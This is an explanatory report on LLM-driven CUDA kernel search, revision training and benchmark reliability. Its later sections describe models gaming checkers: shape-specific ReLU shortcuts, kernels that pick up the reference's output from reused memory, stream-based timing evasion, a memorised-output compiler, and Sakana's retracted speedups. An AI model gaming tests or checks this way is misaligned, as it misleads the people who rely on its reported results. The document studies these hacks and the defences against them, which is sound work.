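Baronio and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question on kernels in July 2025. They compared the open reasoning model QwQ-32B with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, one on single answers and the other, Kevin, on chains of four turns. Each of the three models wrote 128 CUDA kernels per task, divided between new attempts and revisions in three ways.

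The test had 100 tasks, none of them used in training. Twenty came from KernelBench, and Baronio and colleagues made the other 80 with the method used to create its Level 2 tasks. For each task, they took the fastest correct kernel of the 128 and measured its speedup over eager PyTorch on an H200. A task without a correct kernel counted as a speedup of 0. The table gives the average speedup, with the share of tasks solved correctly in brackets.

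| Model | 128 starts, 1 turn | 32 starts, 4 turns | 16 starts, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0.65 (76%) | 1.02 (83%) | 1.10 (82%) |
| Trained on single answers | 0.70 (73%) | 0.81 (79%) | 0.85 (82%) |
| QwQ-32B, no further training | 0.42 (54%) | 0.47 (52%) | 0.53 (57%) |

All three versions did best with the longest chains. Kevin's average speedup rose by 69% from the first column to the last, compared with 21% for the version trained on single answers and 26% for the untrained model.

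The share of tasks with a correct kernel changed much less. Dividing each speedup by that share removes the zeros and gives the average speedup of the best correct kernels. This average rose from 0.86 to 1.34 for Kevin and from 0.78 to 0.93 for the untrained model. Revision therefore mainly produced faster kernels, while most of the gain from AdaExplore's independent draws came from solving more tasks.

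One chain illustrates how this happens. The task was a three-dimensional convolution followed by three light operations.

| Turn | Change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuse all four operations | 1.06 |
| 2 | Attempted improvement | does not compile |
| 3 | Reorder the loops to read memory more efficiently | 0.61 |
| 4 | Try a different loop order | 1.19 |
| 5 and 6 | Small clean-ups | no measurable change |
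| 7 | Fix the filter size at compile time, so the compiler can unroll three loops | 1.93 |

To match this kernel, a fresh draft would need the fusion, the loop order and the unrolling all at once. The chain added them one at a time, with a timing after each. A chain of four turns would have stopped at 1.19.

The experiment tested at most eight turns, so a deeper split might have done better still. The budget counts kernels but not prompt length, and longer chains have much longer prompts. The increase from 1.02 to 1.10 is also small for an average over 100 tasks, because a single task whose speedup rose by 8 would account for all of it.

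### Rewarding a draft for what it leads to

Kevin's steeper gain probably comes from the rewards in its reinforcement learning. In both training runs, a correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and any other kernel scored 0. In the single-answer run, a kernel one typo away from working got the same 0 as nonsense. The model learned to write safe kernels instead of ambitious ones, and its average reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps.

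For Kevin, Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 chains of four turns per task and gave each turn credit for the turns that followed it. If $S_i$ is the score of the kernel at turn $i$ and $T$ is the last turn, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} S_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later scores count for less. An invented chain shows the effect.

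| Turn | Result | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not compile | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Correct, speedup 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| 3 | Wrong output | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Correct, speedup 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The broken first draft earns 0.49 because it led to working kernels; otherwise it would earn 0. The language model can therefore learn to begin with a risky design and repair it using the feedback, which raises the success rate per revision, $b$, in the model above. This could also explain why Kevin did slightly worse than the version trained on single answers when neither could revise (0.65 against 0.70).

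Researchers disagree about whether such credit weakens first drafts. Baronio and colleagues tried several reward formulas and found that this one gave worse first turns than some others but improved most over eight turns. Liu and colleagues gave later turns full credit ($\gamma = 1$) in chains of three, and their first drafts were better than those of a model trained on single turns. Without that credit, first drafts became substantially worse. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, considered the risk serious enough to design a reward tied to the first turn. The three projects used different models and formulas, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

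Training on chains also seems to have kept Kevin's kernels varied. With eight turns per chain, its best speedup kept rising as Baronio and colleagues added chains, while that of the version trained on single answers levelled off. Kevin therefore gained more than that version from both extra turns and extra chains.

### Letting difficulty set the split

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that using the same split for every task is wasteful. They trained PaLM 2, a Google model that is now long out of date, to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. They then gave it a budget of 128 answers per question and varied how many were new, independent attempts and how many were revisions. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to one chain of revisions, while harder ones did best with a mixture of new attempts and revisions.

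This fits the model above if first attempts at easy questions are usually on the right track. By choosing the split according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues could outperform independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, for instance 64 answers instead of 256. Choosing the split this way requires knowing the difficulty in advance, which they estimated from 2,048 answers per question. They did not count that computation in the comparison.

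In the mathematics experiment, a trained model judged the answers because they could not be compiled and timed like kernels, and the revision step turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. A kernel search, by contrast, always keeps its fastest correct program, so a bad revision only uses up one attempt.

More recently, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, and also found that no method was best everywhere. The right choice depended on the problem's difficulty, the type of model and the budget. *Let Me Think!* describes a case that strongly favours depth, reasoning tasks based on whether points in a network are connected, where one long chain of thought is worth exponentially many short ones.

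### Deciding during the search

The search can also learn how to split the budget as it runs. In *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), Misaki, Inoue and colleagues describe AB-MCTS, a tree search that decides at every node whether to write a new child ("wider") or continue below an existing one ("deeper"). AB-MCTS treats writing a new child as an option with its own probability distribution over scores. The UCT rule can't make this choice because it needs each option's average score and number of visits, and a program that hasn't been written yet has neither.

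It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws one random score from each option's distribution and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and it gets another try.

The simplest version keeps two beta distributions at each node, one for new answers and one for continued revision. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each distribution's parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both start at 0.5. Each new score $r$ adds $r$ to $\alpha$ and $1-r$ to $\beta$, and the distribution's mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

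Suppose three new answers have scored 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and two revisions have scored 0.6 and 0.7. The estimated averages are 0.25 for new answers and 0.60 for revisions, and the rule chooses a new answer about 14% of the time. If the next three revisions score 0.1 each, the estimate for revisions drops to 0.35 and the chance of a new answer rises to about 34%. When the rule chooses revision, it picks an existing child by the same kind of random draw and repeats the decision there.

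Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming contest problems with up to 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, it solved more problems than independent sampling and ordinary Monte Carlo tree search at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS did better beyond that. AB-MCTS probably needs that many results before its estimates are useful, so it may add little to a kernel search with 30 attempts.

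On three machine-learning competitions, AB-MCTS generally beat independent sampling at large budgets, though one version finished slightly behind on one competition. None of these experiments included a plain refinement chain, so they don't show that the adaptive rule beats refinement alone. They also measured the budget in model calls instead of tokens.

Misaki and colleagues did not try the method on kernels, and applying it to them would require some changes. A contest program's score is the share of example tests it passes, but a speedup has no upper limit and would need rescaling. The rule also estimates typical scores, so, like UCT with averages, it can undervalue a branch that holds one exceptional kernel.

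*SELF-REDRAFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide whether to revise or start again. After writing each program, the model criticises it without running it, then recommends keeping it, refining it, or discarding the design and starting again. On 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with six models and up to 16 rounds, the option to start again raised the share solved by an average of 0.6 percentage points over refinement alone.

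The gain is small because the models judged their own code poorly. With the option to start again, GPT-4.1 nano fixed 23.0% of its initially wrong programs, up from 19.5%, but broke 2.3% of its correct ones, up from 1.7%. Llama 4 Maverick broke 3.8% of its correct programs, up from 1.7%. A checker would catch these failures, so the option might help more in a kernel search. AdaExplore's large revisions work similarly.

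### Training a model to improve existing kernels

Most calls in a long search start from an existing kernel, so some researchers train models specifically to improve one. *Kernel-Smith* (March 2026) trains its model on only the best steps from each of a set of 40-round evolutionary searches run by Gemini 3 Pro. The model sees the earlier kernels from each selected step and is rewarded for its speedup over the kernel it has to revise.

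The first alternative, training on the first step alone, worked poorly because that step mostly translates PyTorch code into Triton and has little to do with speed. The second was training on every step, but the prompts for later steps contained very good kernels, and the model memorised them instead of learning to improve code.

The trained model and several others then ran in the same 40-round search on KernelBench, with speedups measured relative to eager PyTorch. In the averages, any speedup below 1 counts as 0.

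| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kernel-Smith* (235 billion parameters) | 2.30 | 7.77 | 1.02 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2.30 | 6.89 | 1.14 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.14 | 5.83 | 2.02 | 3.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.46 | 4.78 | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.86 | 3.96 | 0.76 | 2.20 |

The trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 comes entirely from Level 2. On complete networks, Claude Opus 4.6's code was twice as fast, and it beat PyTorch on 77% of tasks overall, against 70% for the trained model. A few very large speedups may explain much of the trained model's higher average. Its lead over Qwen3-235B, a general model of the same size, is wider and holds at every level, so it is better evidence that specialised training helps.

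*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer chains than the systems above. It trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model, to work on one kernel for up to 150 turns, and allowed up to 200 in testing. The model could edit files, compile, run the checker and read profiler output. Training used 6,000 tasks, most of them combinations of PyTorch operations, and 128 GPUs to test the kernels.

Dai and colleagues replaced the raw speedup with a stepped reward of −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch, and 3 for one that also beats torch.compile by more than 5%. This keeps a few huge speedups on easy tasks from dominating training. The full version beat torch.compile on 96.8% of the KernelBench tasks, compared with 60.4% for a version trained on the raw speedup.

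| Model, all in the same loop | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup of correct kernels over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The first and last rows are the most informative because they compare the same model in the same loop before and after training. Two hundred turns did not make up for the untrained model's lack of skill with CUDA. A version trained only to write a kernel in one answer beat torch.compile on 14.1% of the tasks, fewer than the untrained model did with the loop. The training tasks resemble the test tasks, though. Dai and colleagues removed any training program whose structure was more than 90% similar to a KernelBench task, which still allows quite similar programs.

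### When to pay for training instead of search

Training can make each attempt more likely to succeed. In Kevin's experiment, no way of dividing a budget of 128 kernels made up for a lack of training. The untrained model reached 0.53 with its best split, while Kevin reached 0.65 with its worst. A larger budget might have closed the gap, but the untrained model still had no correct kernel for 46% of the tasks after 128 fresh drafts.

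Snell and colleagues worked out a similar trade-off between extra inference and a larger model. Suppose the larger model has $m$ times as many parameters, so that both its pretraining and each of its answers cost about $m$ times as much. For the same total computation, the small model can multiply its usual computation per answer by

$$m + 3(m-1)\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the number of tokens in pretraining and $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the number the model will generate over its lifetime. The 3 appears because pretraining takes about three times as much computation per token as generation. With $m = 14$, a lightly used model ($D_{\text{inf}}$ at 16% of $D_{\text{pre}}$) can use about 258 times as much computation on each answer. If it generates 22 times as many tokens as it was trained on, the factor is only about 16. Extra inference usually worked better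 on easier questions and under light use, while the larger model worked better on hard questions or under heavy use.

Kevin and CUDA Agent needed only further training of an existing model, which costs far less than pretraining a larger one and so pays off after fewer kernels. If training costs $K$ and cuts the search cost per kernel from $c_0$ to $c_1$, it breaks even after $K/(c_0-c_1)$ kernels. Baronio and colleagues put the cost of the AI CUDA Engineer at about $15 per kernel. If $100,000 of training cut that to $5 for an equally good kernel, it would break even after 10,000 kernels. A company that wants 50 kernels would spend less by searching with a general model, unless that model can't write the kernels at all.

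Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads argue that training can remove the need for extensive search. They report that their 9-billion-parameter model matches or exceeds leading closed models on KernelBench. But Kevin's results suggest that training makes search more valuable, since the model trained to revise gained the most from extra turns. Dai and colleagues note that search methods could be added to their trained model.

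A specialised model also loses its advantage when general models improve. In CUDA Agent's loop, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a correct kernel that ran faster than eager PyTorch on 97% of Level 2 tasks, although Dai and colleagues had not trained it to write kernels. A team that pays for training therefore has to write its 10,000 kernels before a better general model makes the specialised one unnecessary.

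## Kernels that only appear correct or fast

Search and training both favour whatever the checker scores highest, so both depend on the third premise, that the score accurately measures correctness and speed. In kernel experiments, the score was often misleading. Some candidates passed the tests without computing the right answer, and others showed large speedups only because the baseline was slow. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting a weakness in the checker instead of doing the task.

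### More attempts find more flaws

In the invented task used earlier, 5% of a model's kernels reach a speedup of 3 and the rest reach 0.8 or 1.2. Here the checker also has a flaw, and one candidate in 1,000 returns wrong numbers but passes and shows a speedup of 50. A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it returns a wrong kernel whenever it has drawn one. The last column counts a wrong kernel as 0.

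| Draws | Chance of returning a wrong kernel | Average reported speedup | Average real speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 | 1.1 |

Real gains stop after about 100 draws, but the risk of selecting a kernel that only appears correct or fast keeps growing. By 1,000 draws, the search is hardly better than a single attempt, although its reported result is 30 times as good.

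Revising earlier programs makes this worse, because later attempts build on the flawed one. If a tree holds 100 correct kernels with speedups near 1 and one kernel with a false speedup of 50, a rule that picks kernels in proportion to their speedups starts about a third of its next attempts from the false one, and a greedy rule starts all of them there.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search that chose a program that only appeared to work. The task was to write a C compiler rather than a GPU kernel, and the search had access to 46 of the tests. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table that stored the expected output for each visible test. The search returned the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

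In an earlier experiment, the same group ran a tree search on 43 KernelBench tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. The search measured only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Zhao and colleagues then put the kernels into complete networks and measured training speed. The share of tasks with a kernel that was faster by itself but did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100.

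These percentages overstate the cheating. A legitimate kernel for an operation that takes 1% of a training step can't speed up training noticeably, yet it counts as a hack here. Part of the rise is automatic, since a task can be counted only after the search finds a kernel that is faster in isolation. The result still shows that the isolated speedup became a worse guide to useful speed as the search went on.

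Zhao and colleagues also had the model review its own search for signs of cheating. When the review followed 15% of the steps, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. The rate was 81.6% when the review followed 10% of the steps and 79.9% when it followed 20%, so the improvement at 15% may be due to chance.

More optimisation does not always lead to more hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a similar test on 38 pairs of kernels and training set-ups, in which the hacking rate fell over successive generations of agents that had rewritten their own programs. But those agents were not selected on kernel tasks, so the result doesn't show that a long search against a weak kernel checker is safe.

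### Narrow tests, constant answers and slow baselines

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tests it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input untouched if it has exactly the shape used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise does the real calculation. It passed the test with a speedup of 374. The test inputs were too narrow, and a single negative number among them would have made the kernel fail.

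The output of some tasks barely depends on the input. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a Level 2 task that averages all the channels of a convolution into one and then applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the result of the convolution has no effect. A generated kernel used 1 at that point and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Better tests would not reject this kernel, because its answer is right for every ordinary input, so the task itself needs to be fixed.

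A slow baseline can make a correct kernel look better than it is. In the diagonal-matrix task, one of Lange and colleagues' kernels was correct and had a speedup of 51 over the reference program. The speedup is that large mainly because the reference runs a general matrix multiplication, which a programmer could avoid with one line of ordinary PyTorch.

### Timing noise

Even with perfect tests and a good baseline, a search can report a speedup that does not exist. Suppose it produces 100 correct kernels that all take exactly as long as the baseline, and each timing has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The fastest of the 100 timings will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the search will report a speedup of about $2.5 \times 2\% = 5\%$.

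| Equally fast kernels | Apparent gain of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |

An error of 2% is plausible. NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* shows an average delay of 2.61 microseconds to launch a kernel, with a standard deviation of 3%. KernelBench averages 100 runs, which reduces run-to-run errors by a factor of ten but doesn't reduce errors that last for the whole measurement, such as those caused by a GPU running at a lower clock speed.

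A fixed speedup threshold is a weak defence against timing noise when a search picks the fastest of many kernels. METR reported how many problems its agents sped up by more than 2%, because smaller gains might be noise. That margin is reasonable for one kernel with a timing error of 1%. But if a search timed 300 equally fast kernels with the same error, the one with the best time would look about 2.9% faster than it is.

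The search can correct for this by using its first timings only to choose a kernel, then timing that kernel and the baseline again, ideally alternating between them. The new timing error is as likely to make the kernel look slower as faster, so the 5% gain disappears on average. If several kernels are close, the search can retime the best ten, choose among them, and time the final choice once more for the report.

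Timing a kernel again can't remove an error that recurs every time. Arellano, an engineer at the kernel-writing company Wafer, timed a kernel at 23.64 microseconds right after loading it and 18.45 after ten warm-up runs. Loading the code had moved the process to a different processor core. KernelBench does only three warm-up runs, whereas Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports timings of matrix kernels after 500, with identical inputs for every kernel and a cleared cache.

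### Sakana's correction

An incorrect kernel can also pass because of how the checker handles memory. The original KernelBench checker ran the PyTorch reference immediately before the candidate. A candidate that allocated output memory without clearing it could receive the memory that still held the reference's answer, and so pass after computing only part of the output, or none of it.

This flaw contributed to a well-known false result. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. The company soon added a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and promised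 a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia article, Ha expected the real gains to be closer to 10% to 100%.

Lange and colleagues published the revised paper in September 2025. Their new system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2. Without the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49, within the range Ha had predicted.

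The 1.49 may be too low, because the filter was strict. Lange and colleagues' lists include 88 of the 200 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked 74 of these as having an inefficient baseline, but some are ordinary, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and ReLU. Leaving out such tasks removes some legitimate chances to fuse operations.

Lange and colleagues also released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting values. It also tests the backward pass, the calculation that training needs to adjust a network's weights. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on the forward pass, but gained less on the backward pass. Kernels for layer normalisation lost speed on shapes that the search had not used, a problem that KernelBench does not detect because its shapes are fixed. Kernels for a block of the ResNet image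 network kept their advantage.

### Repairing the tasks

METR had already filtered the tasks in February 2025. Its first rule removed tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench's tolerance accepts an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes such a task. For example, softmax over 1,000 similar numbers gives results of about 0.001 each.

METR used other rules to flag tasks whose outputs hardly changed between random inputs or were nearly uniform along one dimension. It repaired some by varying the weights and removed the other 45. METR also discarded 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, which are separate queues of GPU work. If a kernel does its work in one stream while the checker times another, the timer stops before the work is finished. METR concluded that one more solution, which was implausibly fast, had probably received the reference's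 answer in reused memory.

KernelBench's developers kept more of the tasks. In Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* (2025), they repaired tasks where possible and replaced only those they could not fix. For instance, they moved the softmax that had followed an average and made recurrent networks take their stored state as an input instead of keeping it between calls. They also added a function, off by default, that draws test inputs from several distributions.

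The new version also enlarged the inputs so that most tests took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. Many of the original tasks finished in microseconds, so the launch delay made up much of the measured time. ReLU took 13 microseconds on an H100, and a delay of 2.6 microseconds would be a fifth of that. ReLU now takes 6.97 milliseconds.

The developers also recommend checking each result against the hardware's limits, using the same lower bound on running time that separates memory-bound from compute-bound kernels. In the enlarged ReLU task, the input has about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so a kernel that reads and writes all of them moves 12.9 billion bytes. An H100 moves at most 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds, so a correct kernel can be at most 1.8 times as fast, and a speedup of 374 is impossible. This check needs no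 extra test inputs, but it can't catch an incorrect kernel whose speedup is within the hardware's limits.

### KernelBench-Verified

These repairs left the baseline's arithmetic unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrected that too. The Meta and Stanford group tested seven models on an H200 in May 2026 and published the results in July. Each model wrote five programs per task from KernelBench's standard prompt, without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted.

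The new baseline uses a number format called TF32. An ordinary 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and 23 for its digits. TF32 keeps the sign and scale bits but only ten digit bits, which gives about three significant decimal digits instead of seven. Tensor Cores can multiply TF32 numbers but not full 32-bit ones. Using TF32 makes large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast on recent NVIDIA GPUs, usually with little loss of accuracy in neural networks.

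PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default, so the original baseline multiplies matrices on the slower ordinary cores. A candidate that calls NVIDIA's library with TF32 switched on looks several times as fast, but a PyTorch user could switch it on with one line of code.

To check correctness, Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original test inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel had to pass all four tests with a tolerance of 0.001. They kept the shapes fixed because fast kernels legitimately depend on knowing them. Negation caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel. The scaled inputs also caught unintentional errors. One normalisation kernel computed variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. It passed on the original inputs but was off by as much as 0.236 on inputs three times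 as large.

GPT-5.5's kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43 with the original tests and baseline, but 0.88 after both were corrected. With the corrections, no model reached 1 on any level. The speedups below cover only tasks for which a model wrote a correct kernel.

| Model | Correct | Speedup | Faster than PyTorch with TF32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80 | 51.4% |
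| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60 | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48 | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47 | 40.9% |

GPT-5.5 beat the new baseline on 53% of the tasks, but its average is below 1 because its slow kernels lost more than its fast ones gained. If Zhang and colleagues had counted each task with a slower kernel as 1, as METR did, the average would be above 1.

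The two corrections affected mostly different tasks. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 tasks, the stricter tests alone affected 11.6%, both affected 2.4%, and neither affected 64.8%. The baseline counted as affecting a task if it cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and the tests counted as affecting a task if at least one model's kernel passed the old tests but failed a new one. The shares for any single model are therefore smaller.

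On Level 2, where matrix multiplication and convolution take most of the time, the change of baseline caused nearly all of the drop in speedup. Using TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. On Level 1, the stricter tests lowered its speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90.

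Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison in BF16, a 16-bit format that PyTorch runs on Tensor Cores by default. On Level 2, GPT-5.5's kernels had a speedup of 1.63, and five of the seven models beat the baseline on average. Tensor Cores multiply BF16 numbers about twice as fast as TF32 numbers, but main memory is no faster. Memory traffic between operations therefore takes up a larger share of the running time, and fusion saves a larger fraction of it. This is good evidence of real gains because the baseline already uses the fast hardware. However, the baseline is still eager PyTorch, and torch.compile could fuse some of the same operations automatically. GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of Level 2 in BF16, compared with 99% in the 32-bit test.

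One of their examples suggests that the 32-bit result is somewhat too harsh. GPT-5.5 fused a matrix multiplication with the four light operations that follow it, and its kernel had a speedup of 1.70 in BF16 but 0.21 in the 32-bit test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.21 to fusion saving too little time to matter, but a small saving cannot make a kernel almost five times slower than the baseline. Their correction replaces the baseline's timing and does not change the candidates, so the kernel's own matrix multiplication probably ran on ordinary cores while the baseline's used TF32. They acknowledge that the correction penalises kernels that leave the multiplication to NVIDIA's library, and call this intended. If the prompt had mentioned TF32, some of these kernels might have done much better.

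The study used only five independent draws, without compiler messages, timings or profiler output, so it did not test search. Kevin used 128 kernels per task, and METR's KernelAgent used 300 attempts. The 0.88 is therefore evidence that single answers from mid-2026 models did not beat a well-configured PyTorch on average, and that the old protocol had hidden this. It does not show that search fails. NVIDIA's AVO searched for seven days and beat expert kernels that already used the hardware well. Zhang and colleagues expect that several rounds of feedback would improve both correctness and speed, but warn that a model could learn to satisfy the hidden tests if the feedback revealed which one had failed.

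### Errors that survive the new tests

Stricter tests reduce the number of wrong kernels but don't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the 453 kernels that passed both corrections and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six of them, and the researchers judged four of these to be genuine hacks. Claude alone flagged eight more, which the researchers describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to fall within the tolerance. At least 12 of the 453 kernels, or about 2.6%, were therefore wrong.

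One of the four kernels computes an average loss over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions. Each column has its own target, but the kernel uses the row's target instead. Because the predictions and targets are random, the average over a billion entries comes out almost the same either way. On real data, where predictions and targets are related, the answer could be badly wrong.

Running a kernel twice on the same input can expose another kind of fault. Wafer's agent wrote a kernel for AMD GPUs that fused three operations and seemed to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel was reading garbage from memory, and it passed every check until the company began to compare repeated runs. The last operation was softmax, whose outputs are often smaller than the tolerance, which may be why the wrong numbers passed.

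Other checks examine the program itself. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that prevents the candidate from accessing the reference's output. Before compiling, the system also looks for programs that contain no kernel of their own or that alter the timing functions. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) first checks whether the program can ever reach its kernel, then uses GPT-5 to look for known kinds of hack. *KernelGenBench* (2026) replaces the kernel with a function that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the program did not need its kernel to produce it.

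A kernel can pass all of these checks and still fail in use. In Zeng, Yang and colleagues' *LLM4LLM* (2026), a generated convolution kernel was much faster than PyTorch's in an isolated test but slowed down the complete network. The isolated test loaded the input from main memory each time. In the network, the previous layer had left the data in the cache, so PyTorch's kernel was already faster and the new kernel's way of reading memory no longer helped. Kernels that read slightly past the end of their data also passed isolated tests, because the neighbouring memory was valid, but could crash in the full model. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore runs each kernel inside a real framework and measures the whole model's accuracy and response times. In this setting, a kernel that reuses a result left over from an earlier run soon makes the model's output wrong.

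### Which earlier results can still be compared

The experiments with published speedups used several different protocols.

| Results | Correctness check | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, February 2025 | Five random inputs, tolerance 0.01 | Eager PyTorch and torch.compile |
| METR, February 2025 | Tolerance 0.01, without 45 flawed tasks | Unoptimised PyTorch |
| Baronio and colleagues (Kevin), July 2025 | Candidate runs before the reference | Eager PyTorch |
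| Lange and colleagues, September 2025 | Several shapes and starting values, tolerance 0.00001 | Eager PyTorch |
| FM Agent, 2025 | Tolerance 0.0001 | torch.compile |
| Zhang and colleagues, July 2026 | Four input distributions, tolerance 0.001 | Eager PyTorch with TF32 |

Speedups from different rows are not comparable, even on the same tasks. A stricter tolerance can also raise the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because most of the kernels that no longer counted as correct were slow.

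Comparisons within a single experiment hold up better. If two methods produce kernels with running times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and both use a baseline that takes $t_0$, the ratio of their speedups is

$$\frac{t_0/t_1}{t_0/t_2} = \frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The baseline cancels when two kernels' speedups on the same task are divided. It also cancels for geometric means over the same tasks. An arithmetic mean gives extra weight to tasks with a poor baseline. Zeng and colleagues' kernels for Level 2 had an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2 on an A100 but a geometric mean of 2.7. The fast_1 score also depends on the baseline. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds is faster than a baseline that takes 8, but slower than the same baseline if TF32 cuts its time to 2.

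The effect of a flawed checker does not cancel as neatly, because more attempts find more flaws. The fairest earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of attempts. They include Kevin's three ways of dividing 128 kernels and Gai and colleagues' test of tree search against a greedy rule. For Kevin, Baronio and colleagues had also closed the memory loophole by running each candidate before the reference. Comparisons between one draw and 50, or between KernelBench's original answers and KernelAgent's 300 attempts, probably favour the method with more attempts somewhat, because of both timing noise and undetected hacks.

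Barnes's results need particular caution because three of his five tasks (12, 14 and 15) are on Lange and colleagues' list of tasks with inefficient baselines.

Timing noise can affect comparisons with expert kernels, such as those in K-Search and AVO, even though a slow PyTorch baseline doesn't. K-Search's kernel for protein structure prediction led the best leaderboard entry by only about 4%. If 30 of its 300 candidates had been equally fast and each timing had a 2% error, choosing the candidate with the fastest timing could have produced a lead of that size by chance. The lead would be convincing if it persisted when the winner was timed again. AVO's evidence is stronger because its kernel also beat the expert kernels in new timings on shapes that the search had not used.

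## When the speed gained repays the search

A correct, faster kernel can still cost more to find than it saves, depending on the cost of the search, the price of GPU time, the size of the speedup and how long the kernel will run.

### The break-even point

Suppose the original kernel would run for $H$ GPU-hours in total. A replacement with speedup $s$ needs $H/s$ hours, so it saves $H(1-1/s)$. If the search costs $C$ dollars and a GPU costs $g$ dollars an hour, the saving covers the cost when

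$$H = \frac{C}{g\,(1-1/s)}$$

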